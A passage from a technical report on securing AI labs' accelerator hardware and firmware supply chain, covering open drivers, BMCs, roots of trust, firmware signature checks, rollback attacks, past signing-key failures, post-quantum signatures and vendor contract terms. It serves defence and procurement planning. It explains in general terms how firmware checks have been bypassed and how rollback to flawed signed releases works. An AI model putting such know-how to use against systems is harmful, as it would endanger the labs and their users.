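The same limit applies to Nvdriver, which an outside developer wrote with Claude's help. *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (Linuxiac, 2026) describes it as reverse-engineered. According to HardverFokusz.hu, its developer reports 95–123% of the official driver's speed on cards that include consumer models up to the RTX 50 series and the older Tesla V100. The cards named do not include the H100 or B200. *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that Nvdriver enables direct transfers between GPUs, including on cards where NVIDIA's driver blocks them. NVIDIA evidently enforces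 some restrictions in the driver, which can be replaced, but the chip itself checks the firmware's signature.

### AMD's more open stack

A lab can build far more of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, than of CUDA itself. AMD publishes the source of its main math libraries, compiler and assembler, and its kernel driver is part of Linux. The source of rocBLAS, AMD's matrix library, is public, although Yang and colleagues call it closed. AMD also documents its chips' instructions. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes custom routines for MI250 accelerators that were written using the published manual.

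The model in that project stores many of its weights in a 4-bit format that the MI250's matrix hardware does not support, and the port needed work on correctness as well as speed. Open libraries can come fairly close to the speed of AMD's tuned ones. *tritonBLAS* (2025), a Triton matrix library, was 13.9% slower on average in one set of tests.

AMD's accelerators have internal processors for security, power management and scheduling, and AMD still supplies most of their firmware as closed, signed binaries. A lab that moves from NVIDIA to AMD can replace ptxas, the user-mode driver and the libraries with its own builds, but it can't rebuild that firmware.

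### Management controllers

OpenBMC is an open-source, Linux-based operating system for baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Its backers include Google, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. It would let a lab audit and rebuild the software on the BMC, one of the most dangerous components in a server. Meta does this for servers it designs.

When a server comes with OpenBMC already installed, the board maker has taken the public code, added drivers and often closed programs for its own hardware, then compiled and signed the result. If the BMC accepts only firmware signed by the maker, the lab has to run the maker's binary, even though much of its source code is public. For example, NVIDIA bases the BMC software for its BlueField cards on OpenBMC but ships it to customers as a finished image.

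To run its own build, the lab needs the complete source for that exact board, including the code that controls fans, power and the GPU tray. It also needs a way to make the hardware accept its signing key. On a DGX B200, an external root-of-trust chip checks the BMC's firmware, so that chip would have to accept the key as well. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has offered a procedure on some ProLiant servers that transfers control of the BMC to the customer, who can then run OpenBMC. A lab should settle how the hardware will accept its key before buying, because a maker that has permanently set only its own key in the chip may be unable to add another.

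The lab then has to maintain its build, which means porting every security fix and testing it on each server model. A bad update can leave thousands of machines without remote management. This work is reasonable for a company that designs its own servers, but hard for one that buys a few models from several suppliers.

### Open roots of trust and owner signatures

Caliptra and OpenTitan are open designs for the root of trust, the hardware and fixed code that make the first check at boot. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022 as a block that chip makers build into larger chips such as CPUs and GPUs. Google and the non-profit lowRISC lead OpenTitan, which can also be a separate chip that checks the firmware of the components around it. Both projects publish their circuit designs and code.

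Caliptra can require both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware. The chip holds a hash of the vendor's public key and can also hold a hash of the owner's. At startup, fixed code in the chip checks the vendor's signature, then the owner's, and rejects firmware that lacks either one. The owner's check is optional, so the chip or server maker has to give the buyer a way to set the owner's key.

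When firmware needs both the vendor's and the lab's signatures, an attacker who steals the vendor's signing key, or a government that compels the vendor to sign a special version, can't install it without the lab's key as well. The lab can only block firmware, though, because running its own build would still require the vendor's signature. If the lab can't read the code, it may also approve a malicious release that looks like any other update.

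On an OpenTitan chip, the maker signs the first piece of replaceable code, and the owner signs what runs after it. The owner can therefore write and install most of the chip's software without asking the maker.

Caliptra's two checks cover its own firmware. The way the chip maker connects the Caliptra block determines whether the rest of a GPU's firmware needs the owner's approval. A buyer also cannot easily check that the factory built the circuit in the published design.

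A vendor's support for these projects is weak evidence about its current products. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start from NVIDIA's own FSP, and the external root-of-trust chips in the DGX B200 come from Microchip. The first announced product for Nuvoton's OpenTitan chip was the Chromebook, a laptop. A buyer should ask about each chip separately and early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features have to be in an accelerator's design before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a request made after launch can only affect a later generation.

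### In-house chips

Designing the accelerator in-house, as Google did with its TPU and Amazon with Trainium, is the most expensive way to apply SA-20. The company that designs the chip holds the firmware's source code and signing key, and can read and rebuild the compiler. It can also add protections that commercial chips lack. For example, the SL5 draft calls for an accelerator that controls its own memory isolation, but Blackwell's depends on a protected environment in the server's CPU.

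Software for an in-house chip can be fast. Meta's engineers report in *Triton for MTIA* (2026) that Triton matrix routines consistently reached over 80% of the theoretical limit of the company's MTIA chip, about as fast as code that experts had tuned by hand. But designing a chip takes years and a large specialist team, and the company has to repeat much of the work for every generation.

Whether a chip is in-house also depends on who is using it. The TPU is in-house for Google's own researchers, but Anthropic rents both TPUs and Trainium, so Google and Amazon are its vendors. Outside users of TPUs get the compiler and runtime in a binary library called libtpu, so a lab that moves to TPUs to avoid cuBLAS and the GSP still depends on closed code, from Google instead of NVIDIA.

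Even a company that designs its own chip relies on others to make it. TSMC manufactures TPUs and Trainium, Broadcom has helped to design TPUs, and the memory comes from companies such as SK Hynix and Samsung. Engineers lay out the circuits with closed design software and usually license some circuit blocks from other firms. A few of these blocks need their own firmware. Unlike a GPU vendor, these suppliers can't send a malicious update to a running cluster, but if one of them adds malicious circuitry to the chip, no update can remove it.

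Some labs will use several kinds of chip at once, and the SL5 draft recommends a diverse supply base where feasible. This protects a lab well against a vendor that ends support, since work can move to the other chips. It does less to keep model weights secret, because a model that runs on three vendors' accelerators exposes its weights to three sets of closed firmware, and an attacker needs to compromise only one.

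## Checking the vendor's signature on each release

A lab that cannot replace a component has to keep installing the vendor's binaries. With most firmware, the device itself checks the vendor's digital signature before accepting a new release. The lab cannot change this check, but it needs to know what the check covers, because the check may be the only thing that stops an attacker with administrator access from reprogramming the chip.

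### The check step by step

Devices differ in the details, but a full check has four steps:

1. The device computes a hash of the firmware image.
2. It uses the vendor's public key to verify that the signature supplied with the image matches the hash. The key, or a hash of the key, is fixed in the hardware so that an attacker cannot substitute another one.
3. It compares the image's version number with a stored minimum. The version number has to be inside the signed data, or an attacker could simply edit it.
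4. If the image passes, the device loads it. Otherwise the device refuses it.

For the first code that the driver sends to a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, the Linux kernel documentation gives the hash function as SHA-384 and the signature algorithm as RSA with a 3,072-bit key. To make an RSA key pair, the vendor chooses two large secret primes and publishes their product *n*, along with a small number *e*. From the primes it calculates a secret number *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *d* and then to the power *e*, modulo *n*, gives back the original number. If *h* is the image's hash, padded to the length of *n*, the signature is

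*s* = *h*ᵈ mod *n*

and the device checks that

*s*ᵉ mod *n* = *h*

Some padding schemes make the second step slightly more complicated. Anyone who knows *n* and *e* can check the signature, but signing a new image requires *d*. The only publicly known general way to find *d* from the public key is to factor *n* into its two primes, which nobody is known to have done for a number of this size.

### The boot sequence on a Hopper GPU

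A Hopper GPU such as the H100 checks its firmware in stages. Each piece of code checks the next one before letting it run.

| Code | Where it is stored | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| FSP firmware | Flash memory on the board | External root-of-trust chip, then the FSP's own read-only code |
| GSP-FMC | Server's disk, with the driver | FSP |
| GSP-RM | Server's disk, with the driver | GSP-FMC |

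On boards with an external root of trust, that chip starts first and controls the flash memory, including which updates can be written to it. In *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company engineer explained that this chip checks the firmware of the FSP, the GPU's security processor, and that the FSP's read-only code then checks it again. An attacker who finds a bug in one checker still has to get past the other. The engineer did not say whether the two checks use different keys. If they use the same key, an attacker who steals it can sign firmware that passes both checks.

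Once the FSP is running, the driver copies two more programs from the disk into ordinary server memory. The GSP-FMC ("First Mutable Code") is a small loader, and the GSP-RM is the large resource manager that does most of the GSP's work. An attacker who controls the server can alter both files while they are there. According to Gu and colleagues, the FSP copies the GSP-FMC before verifying it, and the GSP-FMC copies the GSP-RM into GPU memory before verifying that. If the GPU instead checked a file in server memory and copied it afterwards, the attacker could swap the file in between.

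According to the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), hardware also prevents anyone from modifying the loaded firmware until the next reset.

Public documents don't make clear how the FSP authenticates the public key it uses to check the GSP-FMC's signature. The driver supplies this key in its message to the FSP. If the FSP trusted any key it received, an attacker could sign malicious firmware with a new key and send both. The FSP presumably compares the key with a value fixed in the chip. This is common practice, and without such a check the white paper's statement that the GPU runs only NVIDIA-signed firmware would make no sense. But the kernel documentation doesn't describe that comparison, and the code that would perform it is closed.

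The components that check signatures also run partly on vendor binaries. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2*, a firmware release for the DGX H100 and H200, includes new firmware for the two external root-of-trust chips that protect the BMC and the server's boot firmware. Only the code in the chips' read-only memory is permanent, and a lab cannot read or replace it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the exact bytes of the release at some time, provided the algorithm is unbroken and the device checks the signature correctly.

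A valid signature shows only that the vendor's signing system accepted the file. It doesn't prove that the code is sound. In 2025, for example, researchers disclosed a flaw in genuine releases of AMI's BMC software that let attackers bypass the login. A signature also doesn't prove that the vendor built the binary from any particular source code. If an outside reviewer has approved the source of version 12, the signature on the version 12 binary doesn't prove that the binary was built from that source.

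The signature also doesn't show whether the vendor made the file for one customer or for all of them. A lab can partly guard against a version made only for it by comparing the hashes of its files with the hashes of the files other customers received. Matching hashes make a targeted version unlikely, though every customer may have the same bad file.

Signature checks also don't cover settings. The FSP can switch features such as memory error correction and confidential computing mode without changing the firmware, so an attacker who can change one of these settings may weaken the GPU while every signature remains valid. To detect this, a lab has to check the settings as well as the firmware versions. Hardware attestation can report some of these settings.

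### Old releases with valid signatures

A signature on an old release stays mathematically valid. If version 5 fixes a security hole in version 4, an attacker who can install firmware may reinstall version 4 and exploit the hole. This is called a rollback attack, and the stored minimum version in step 3 defends against it. Vendors often keep the minimum in one-time fuses inside the chip, so it can go up but never down.

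NVIDIA's older Ampere generation has a similar mechanism. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the image of one Ampere boot program has room for several RSA signatures and a field for the versions they belong to. The Nova driver reads a version number from the chip's fuses and selects the matching signature. This appears to let NVIDIA issue one file that works on chips with different minimum versions, and to make an older file stop working once the fuses record a newer version that none of its signatures match.

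NVIDIA has documented two limits on downgrading firmware on its newer hardware. A note in the *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use NVIDIA's confidential computing features that they cannot downgrade Hopper server firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. The *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* set a similar minimum version, 40.45.1020, for the network card. Both documents call the downgrade "not supported", which could mean that the device refuses the old file or only that NVIDIA won't help a customer who installs it. A lab should try the downgrade on a spare machine to find out.

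A device that enforces a minimum firmware version still accepts signed releases older than the current one. The DGX B300 firmware list from August 2026 has version 40.48.1132 for the ConnectX-8. If the minimum is still 40.45.1020, an attacker can install any signed release between the two, including ones with flaws that NVIDIA has since fixed.

Rollback is easiest for the GSP firmware, because it comes from the server's disk each time the driver starts the GPU. An attacker who controls the operating system can install an older driver package with its matching firmware without writing to any chip. The message the driver sends to the FSP has no separate version field, so if Hopper enforces a minimum version for this firmware, it must use a version number inside the signed files.

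Vendors have good reason not to raise the minimum version with every release. New firmware sometimes has worse bugs than the old, and a customer whose GPUs start hanging after an update will want to go back. Raising the minimum can also stop a lab from falling back on a version it has spent months testing. This is a serious loss for training clusters, where a day of downtime is very expensive. A sensible compromise is to run a new release on a few machines first, and accept a higher minimum on the rest only after the release has proved stable. The lab should then delete the old images from its update servers and investigate any device whose version number goes down.

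### How signature checks have failed

Five incidents since 2020 show how an attacker can get past a signature check without breaking any cryptography.

The intruders in SolarWinds' systems got malicious code signed without needing to steal a key. CrowdStrike, the security company that later examined the build servers, found a tool that waited for SolarWinds' Orion software to start compiling, replaced one source file with a malicious version, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. A reviewer who read the company's source repository would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious file existed only during the build. SolarWinds told the US securities regulator in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected release. The White House later said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100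 companies.

In February 2022 the Lapsus$ group broke into NVIDIA and then leaked some of what it took, including two code-signing certificates. Within days, researchers found malware that criminals had signed with them. Both certificates had expired years before, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them under a compatibility rule for old certificates. The certificates were for Windows software, and there is no public evidence that Lapsus$ got the keys for GPU firmware, which a careful company would keep in separate hardware. Still, NVIDIA's firmware key matters more to AI labs than any other supplier's, and the company has lost signing keys once. Expiry dates would do little to protect firmware, because a chip that has just powered on usually has no trustworthy clock.

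In 2023, a ransomware group published data stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. Binarly, a firmware security company, found that the data included the keys that sign firmware updates for 57 MSI products, and Intel Boot Guard keys that affected 116 MSI products. Boot Guard checks a computer's first boot code against a key whose hash the manufacturer has burned into the chipset. MSI could use a new key on new models, but it could not change the hash in machines it had already sold.

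**PKfail, 2024.** Servers and PCs use UEFI Secure Boot to check the operating system's boot loader. A platform key controls which other keys the machine accepts. In July 2024, Binarly reported that hundreds of models from companies including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro had shipped with a test platform key from AMI, which supplies boot firmware to many manufacturers. The key was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and manufacturers should have replaced it with their own. Someone had already leaked its private half online, so an attacker with administrator access to an affected machine could use it to authorise malicious boot code. The earliest affected firmware dated from 2012.

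A lab can find this problem itself by checking every server for a test key, because the platform key's certificate is readable from the operating system. This takes very little work compared with most other measures open to a lab. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, has published guidance on managing Secure Boot configurations (NSA, 2025).

**Supermicro, 2025.** Supermicro's signature check was faulty, though its signing keys were safe. Its BMC firmware images included a table listing which parts of the image to hash. An attacker could alter the table so that the checker hashed genuine code in one place while the BMC installed modified code from another. NVIDIA's security researchers found the first flaw of this kind, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. In September 2025 Binarly disclosed a way around the fix and a second, related flaw that also defeated the board's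 hardware root of trust. Supermicro knew of no attacks in the wild. An attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC, but firmware signature checks are meant to withstand attackers who already have that access.

Supermicro makes many of the servers that AI companies buy, so this case is the closest of the five to an AI lab's own hardware. It is also the only one that a customer could have discovered by testing a device before buying it.

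### Relying on the manufacturer's key

Control SI-7(10) in the SL5 draft requires the manufacturer's signature on firmware for AI accelerators in what Thiergart and colleagues call Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of a lab's network that hold its most sensitive models. The accelerator must verify firmware with keys that the manufacturer embedded in the hardware, and must reject anything unsigned or wrongly signed even if an attacker has full control of the host server. The draft also calls for "hardware-protected firmware storage". On Hopper, the flash memory behind an external root of trust arguably meets that description, but the GSP firmware is stored on the server's disk, which does not, so only the signature check protects it.

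Checking the vendor's signature is worthwhile because it stops an attacker who breaks into a lab's servers from installing their own GPU firmware. Most attackers have no way around this check.

Signature checking also depends on the manufacturer keeping its signing keys secret. NVIDIA has not published how many firmware keys it uses, but a manufacturer typically uses the same few for a whole generation of chips. A thief with one of those keys could sign malicious firmware that would be accepted by those chips at every lab, which makes the key a more valuable target than any single lab's systems. The thief would still have to deliver the firmware to each GPU, so limiting who can send updates remains useful after a theft.

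Thiergart and colleagues are less willing to depend on one supplier where an SL5 network connects two facilities. There they require at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, following an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two". If one manufacturer's product has a flaw, the other still protects the traffic. SI-7(10) has no equivalent requirement for firmware. The closest equivalent would be hardware that requires the owner's signature as well as the vendor's, which Caliptra can do.

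A neighbouring control, SI-7(15), extends signature checks to all code that runs on the accelerator, including the small programs that do individual calculations. It incorporates American government guidance that lets an organisation choose which certificates to recognise, so a lab could sign this code with its own key. This would limit what an attacker can run on a GPU with uncompromised firmware, but malicious firmware with a valid signature could skip the check because it runs at a lower level.

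SI-7(10) also has two gaps that a later draft could easily close. It sets no minimum version, so an accelerator that accepts every release its maker has ever signed would comply. It also doesn't specify a signature algorithm, a choice that became more urgent in late 2026.

### When the algorithm weakens

If someone found a fast way to calculate a signature algorithm's private keys from its public ones, the immediate effect on customers would be the same as if someone had stolen the key of every vendor using that algorithm. But the attacker would not need to break in anywhere, and no vendor would notice a theft.

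Recovering from a broken signature algorithm is much harder than recovering from a stolen key. A vendor whose key has leaked can switch to a spare one, if the chip has room for it. If the algorithm is broken, an attacker can also work out the private half of any new key of the same kind, so the device needs a different algorithm.

A vendor can change the signing key or algorithm for ordinary software through an update. In April 2022, NVIDIA replaced the key that signs its CUDA packages for Linux, and customers only had to install the new public key on their servers. A boot ROM cannot take such an update because both the key and the program that checks signatures are part of the chip.

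A vendor might move the later stages of the boot to a new signature algorithm. On Hopper, for example, NVIDIA could perhaps release FSP firmware that requires a stronger signature on the GSP-FMC. This would help only while something else kept attackers from writing to the flash memory, because the read-only code would still accept FSP firmware signed with the old algorithm. An attacker who could forge those signatures and write to the flash could install FSP firmware that skips the new check.

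On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had independently found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used online while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They had reported the findings to the US government and said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

A lab cannot tell from the statement whether its GPUs are affected. The companies' remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms that should withstand quantum computers, and they explain that the new standards rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses. Those standards replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so the findings probably concern one of these two families. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use RSA to check the GSP-FMC. NVIDIA (2025) lists an elliptic-curve algorithm, P-384, for the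 hardware attestations that its network cards sign. Either algorithm may be weaker than people believed, or both, or neither.

Some security professionals had played down the danger a few days earlier. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) quotes Keenan Skelly, the head of Divergent Labs, as saying that "nobody broke RSA". She was commenting on the government's warning of 2 December, before the companies made their statement, and her remark is not good evidence about findings that remain secret. She did say that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust deserve the most attention, because owners will have to replace the devices instead of patching them.

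The NSA made the same point in that warning. It advised operators of the most sensitive American government systems to list the algorithms that check their firmware, and to give priority to quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust, since these may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". For equipment already in use, its advice includes planning to replace hardware. This is less optimistic than the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, published two months earlier, in which an official said the new algorithms can often run on existing hardware. Both can be right, because operators can install a new algorithm for a server's processor to run but can't add one to a boot ROM.

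Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They can migrate their websites, internal networks and code signing, but not the boot ROM of a GPU they bought from NVIDIA, and replacing whole clusters by then would be impractical.

### Post-quantum signatures for firmware

Suitable replacements already exist, and they differ in what has to remain hard for the signature to be safe.

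| Algorithm | What an attacker would have to do | Signature size | Large quantum computer breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3,072-bit | Factor a large number | 384 bytes | Yes |
| ECDSA P-384 | Solve a problem on an elliptic curve | 96 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions | 4,627 bytes | No known way |
| LMS | Break a hash function | 1,620 bytes in Caliptra's version | No known way |
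| SLH-DSA | Break a hash function | 7,856 bytes or more | No known way |

The larger signatures are a nuisance on busy networks but hardly matter for a firmware file of many megabytes. The larger public keys hardly matter either, because the chip can store just a hash of the key.

Each LMS signature uses up a one-time key, and a vendor that uses the same key twice may enable an attacker to forge signatures. The vendor therefore has to keep a perfectly reliable record of used keys, even after a crash or when restoring a backup. LMS suits firmware quite well because a vendor signs only a modest number of releases, all in one closely guarded place. It would be a bad choice for a web server that signs thousands of messages a second. SLH-DSA doesn't require a record of used keys, but its signatures are longer.

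Research that Anthropic published in late November 2026 on the lattice mathematics behind ML-DSA adds to the case for the hash-based options. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the method does not break the standard in practice, but that the company is "somewhat less confident" in the standard's mathematics over the long run. These results are separate from the secret ones that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. If lattices turn out to be weaker than expected, a web server can change algorithms, but a chip designed in 2027 may still be checking signatures with its original algorithm in 2035. For a key fixed in silicon, it makes sense to rely on as few assumptions as possible, and every algorithm in the table already needs a secure hash function.

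A designer can also require two signatures of different kinds, so that an attacker has to break both. For example, Caliptra's first version checks an elliptic-curve signature and optionally an LMS one, and its second version can pair the elliptic-curve signature with either LMS or ML-DSA. OpenTitan chips can check SLH-DSA signatures at boot. Chip makers can therefore already use open designs that support post-quantum firmware checks.

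NVIDIA's current GPUs lag behind these designs, at least in the stage that the kernel documentation describes, where RSA is the only signature algorithm for both Hopper and Blackwell. RSA would not satisfy CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms, which permits LMS, a similar scheme called XMSS, and ML-DSA for signing firmware.

Government deadlines should put some pressure on vendors. Otto reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and that an executive order has moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. These rules do not apply to AI labs' own clusters, but the labs buy much of the same hardware as the government and will benefit if vendors redesign it.

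Post-quantum signatures are likely to arrive later than post-quantum encryption. In January 2026, the American civilian cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) listed types of product that use post-quantum standards. The vendor PQShield notes in *CISA helps identify product categories ready for transition to PQC* that even the widely available types, such as browsers and cloud services, often protect data with the new algorithms before all of their signatures have changed. A supplier's claim to be "quantum-safe" may therefore refer only to encrypted traffic. A lab choosing its next generation of GPUs should ask which algorithm the boot ROM uses to check the first replaceable code, and get a separate answer for the BMC, the network cards and the external root-of-trust chips.

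## Writing security evidence and source escrow into the purchase contract

A valid signature on firmware is almost no evidence of how the vendor wrote, tested and built it. A lab can ask for that evidence in the purchase contract, along with a right to the source code if the vendor stops supporting the product. Vendors' standard terms usually offer neither, so the lab has to negotiate.

| Contract term | Who vouches for it | How the lab can check | What a false statement costs the vendor |
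|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor attestation | A senior executive | Ask for the records behind it, such as test logs | Damages up to the contract's cap, and federal penalties if the government received the same statement |
| SBOM | Whoever generated the list | Search the binary for components missing from the list | Damages, and possibly a fine if EU regulators received it |
| Build provenance | The vendor's build system | Verify the signature and compare hashes | Damages |
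| Independent test report | The testing company | Speak to the testers and confirm which version they tested | Damages, and the tester may lose its accreditation |
| Notice of flaws | The vendor | Compare its dates with researchers' published timelines | An agreed penalty, and possibly an EU fine |
| The same duties for subcontractors | The vendor, on behalf of companies the lab has no contract with | Ask to see the signed clauses | Damages from the vendor |

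### Vendor attestations

A vendor attestation is a company's written statement about how it develops and secures its software. The US government began requiring attestations after the SolarWinds breach. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022) required federal agencies to use only software whose producers attested to following a set of secure development practices. Shalanda Young issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the White House. It defined software to include firmware and products containing software, so the rule covered GPU servers.

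CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contains the wording that vendors signed. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested that the company protected its build environments, used multi-factor authentication, checked for vulnerabilities before each release and let outsiders report flaws. CISA estimated that the form would take three hours and 20 minutes.

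A company could sign the form honestly and still have weak security. The signatory attested "to the best of my knowledge" and promised only a "good-faith effort" to keep the source code supply chain trustworthy. The form covered code the company had written itself, but for components from other suppliers it required only a promise to manage their risks. One signature could also cover every product and all future versions, so it was not evidence about any particular binary.

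A vendor could instead attach a report by an approved outside assessor, in which case nobody at the company had to sign. A lab should ask for both the report and a signature, because the assessor is more independent but only the vendor's signature commits the vendor.

The government never began routinely checking these statements. Vendors had until June 2024 to submit the form for critical software and until September 2024 for the rest, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form*. Both dates were a year later than Young had planned. In January 2025, an executive order by President Biden directed CISA to develop a programme to audit and verify attestations and the records behind them, according to National Law Review. President Trump removed that directive in June 2025, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Modifies Cybersecurity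 Requirements to Be Imposed on Federal Contractors* (2025) lists it among the main deletions.

On 23 January 2026, Young's successor, Vought (2026), rescinded the 2022 rule itself in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He called its processes "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory and set their own policies, and they may continue to use the form.

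SAFECode, a software industry group, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, its director, Lipner, argued that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements, and that one attestation served the whole government. If every agency now invents its own version, vendors will have more paperwork. Lipner also explained that the old form was easy to complete because vendors only had to state that they followed the practices. They did not have to describe their process or hand over any records, so the statement was also weak evidence.

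The form is still public, and a vendor that signed it in 2024 should find it easy to sign again. A lab could use it as a first draft, then name the exact firmware it is buying, delete the exclusion for other suppliers' components and add a right to see the records.

### What a false statement costs

A wilfully false statement on the federal form could be a crime. Companies that mislead the government about security can also be sued under the False Claims Act, the main American civil law against defrauding the government. Nine cybersecurity settlements brought in $52 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026). That is under $6 million per case, and less than 1% of the $6.8 billion recovered under the Act that year.

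The closest case to a lab's situation concerns a product with insecure software. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million to resolve allegations that it sold vulnerable systems to agencies between 2016 and 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*. It also allegedly claimed falsely to follow cybersecurity standards, as Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2025) reports. The department maintained that the claims were false whether or not a breach occurred, according to National Law Review.

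These cases have continued since the attestation rule ended. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement* describes one from September 2026, in which Honeywell Aerospace paid about $2 million over the security requirements in a defence contract. Sums like these would hardly affect a large chip maker, but the whistleblower provisions may be a stronger deterrent. SecurityWeek reports that the former Illumina employee who brought the Illumina case will receive $1.9 million of the settlement, so a vendor's engineers have a strong financial reason to report a false statement.

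An AI lab can't sue for its own losses under the False Claims Act, which protects federal money. It would have to sue for breach of contract or fraud, and the liability cap normally limits what it can recover for breach of contract. With a cap like the ten dollars in NVIDIA's CUDA licence, even detailed promises are worth very little. The lab should negotiate the cap first, or exempt claims over false security statements from it. Stolen weights are hard to value in court, so the contract could set a fixed payment for each false statement or late notice. A lab can also ask for the same signed statement that the vendor gives a federal agency, which would expose the vendor to the federal penalties if the statement is false.

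### SBOMs

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. When someone finds a flaw in a common library, a lab with good SBOMs can search them to see which devices contain that library. SBOMs would help with the BMC firmware bundles for which NVIDIA gives only a single version number.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 other agencies, raised the recommended number of data fields from seven to 17. The new fields include the SBOM author's digital signature, a hash of each component, and whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build. An SBOM should cover every component, including the components of components. If a field is empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or withheld. The guidance creates no legal duty, so a lab that wants such an SBOM has to require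 it in the contract.

The minimum elements don't include a test of whether the list is complete. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the signature identifies the author and the hashes identify files, but neither reveals missing components. It cites a 2023 experiment on 26 open-source Java projects in which six tools could produce different lists for the same project.

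Larger studies have found similar problems. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) compared the SBOMs that GitHub's built-in tool, Syft, Trivy and the Microsoft SBOM Tool generated for 10,000 popular open-source projects in ten programming languages. None of GitHub's SBOMs fully met even the older seven-field standard, because they lacked the supplier's name, though they included most other core information. Syft and Trivy often left out exact version numbers, which a customer needs to tell whether a known flaw applies.

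*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) measured the tools' accuracy on a set of Python projects whose contents were already known. The tools were moderately accurate at finding packages and poor at identifying suppliers and licences. One GitHub tool got 66.6% of version fields right. Such tests are difficult because researchers do not agree on what counts as a component. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) tries to solve this problem with purpose-built test projects. Missing components are the most serious error, because a search for a flaw in one will wrongly find nothing.

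These were open-source projects, where a tool can read many dependencies from the package manager's files. Firmware is often written in C and may contain code that a developer copied in years ago, with no record for a tool to find. However, a firmware vendor is in a much better position than an outsider with a binary, because it has the source and can make the list during the build.

At a 2024 meeting of 12 practitioners from nine companies, participants said they had to trust vendors' SBOMs completely. They could verify one only by reverse engineering the product, which none of them could do sustainably (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025, *S3C2 Summit 2024-09*). Some vendors supplied an SBOM for the original product but not for its updates. Vendors also pushed back when customers asked about a vulnerable component, often because the product never used the faulty part.

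The contract should require the vendor to generate an SBOM during the build of every release, with a hash that matches the file the lab installs. The lab can then pay someone to take apart a few releases and look for unlisted components. A lab that rents its servers should ask the cloud provider for an SBOM of the running system, as Vought recommends to agencies that use cloud platforms.

Even a perfect SBOM is little help against deliberate sabotage. If an attacker puts a backdoor in the vendor's own code, the SBOM will still list the same component under the same name.

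### Build provenance and test reports

Build provenance is a record of how a binary was built. The build system records which version of the source it used, what steps it ran and the hash of the result. Under SLSA, the framework that RAND asks suppliers to follow at SL4, Level 1 requires only that the record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs it. Level 3 also isolates builds from each other and prevents the build steps from accessing the signing secret.

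The lab can check the record's signature and confirm that the hash matches the firmware it received. If a thief signs malicious firmware with the vendor's stolen key but can't access the build system, that firmware will have no valid record. The lab still can't inspect the source version named in the record. A provenance record might also have failed to reveal the SolarWinds attack, because the intruders swapped a file during the build and the record could have named the usual, clean source.

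Few customers seem to receive these records. One participant at the 2024 meeting said that customers were not yet getting records in in-toto, a common format. Vendors typically declare their own SLSA level, and Rahman and colleagues note that these declarations can be misleading or invented. A lab should therefore ask for the signed record for each release rather than rely on the declared level.

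An independent test report can give stronger evidence, depending on what the testers examined. The vendor usually chooses and pays them, and may limit them to a part of the product it expects to pass. A useful report states the hash of the tested firmware, how many days the testers spent, whether they had the source code, and which problems the vendor has not fixed. If the report covers version 11 and the lab runs version 12, the vendor should explain what changed.

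Control SR-5(2) in the SL5 draft calls for an organisation to assess a component before selecting, accepting, modifying or updating it. The organisation's staff or outsiders can do the assessment. A lab therefore needs early access to sample devices and releases, and written permission to reverse engineer them. NVIDIA's standard licences forbid reverse engineering. Permission to test may be more useful to the lab than any document the vendor can provide.

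### Notice of flaws and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

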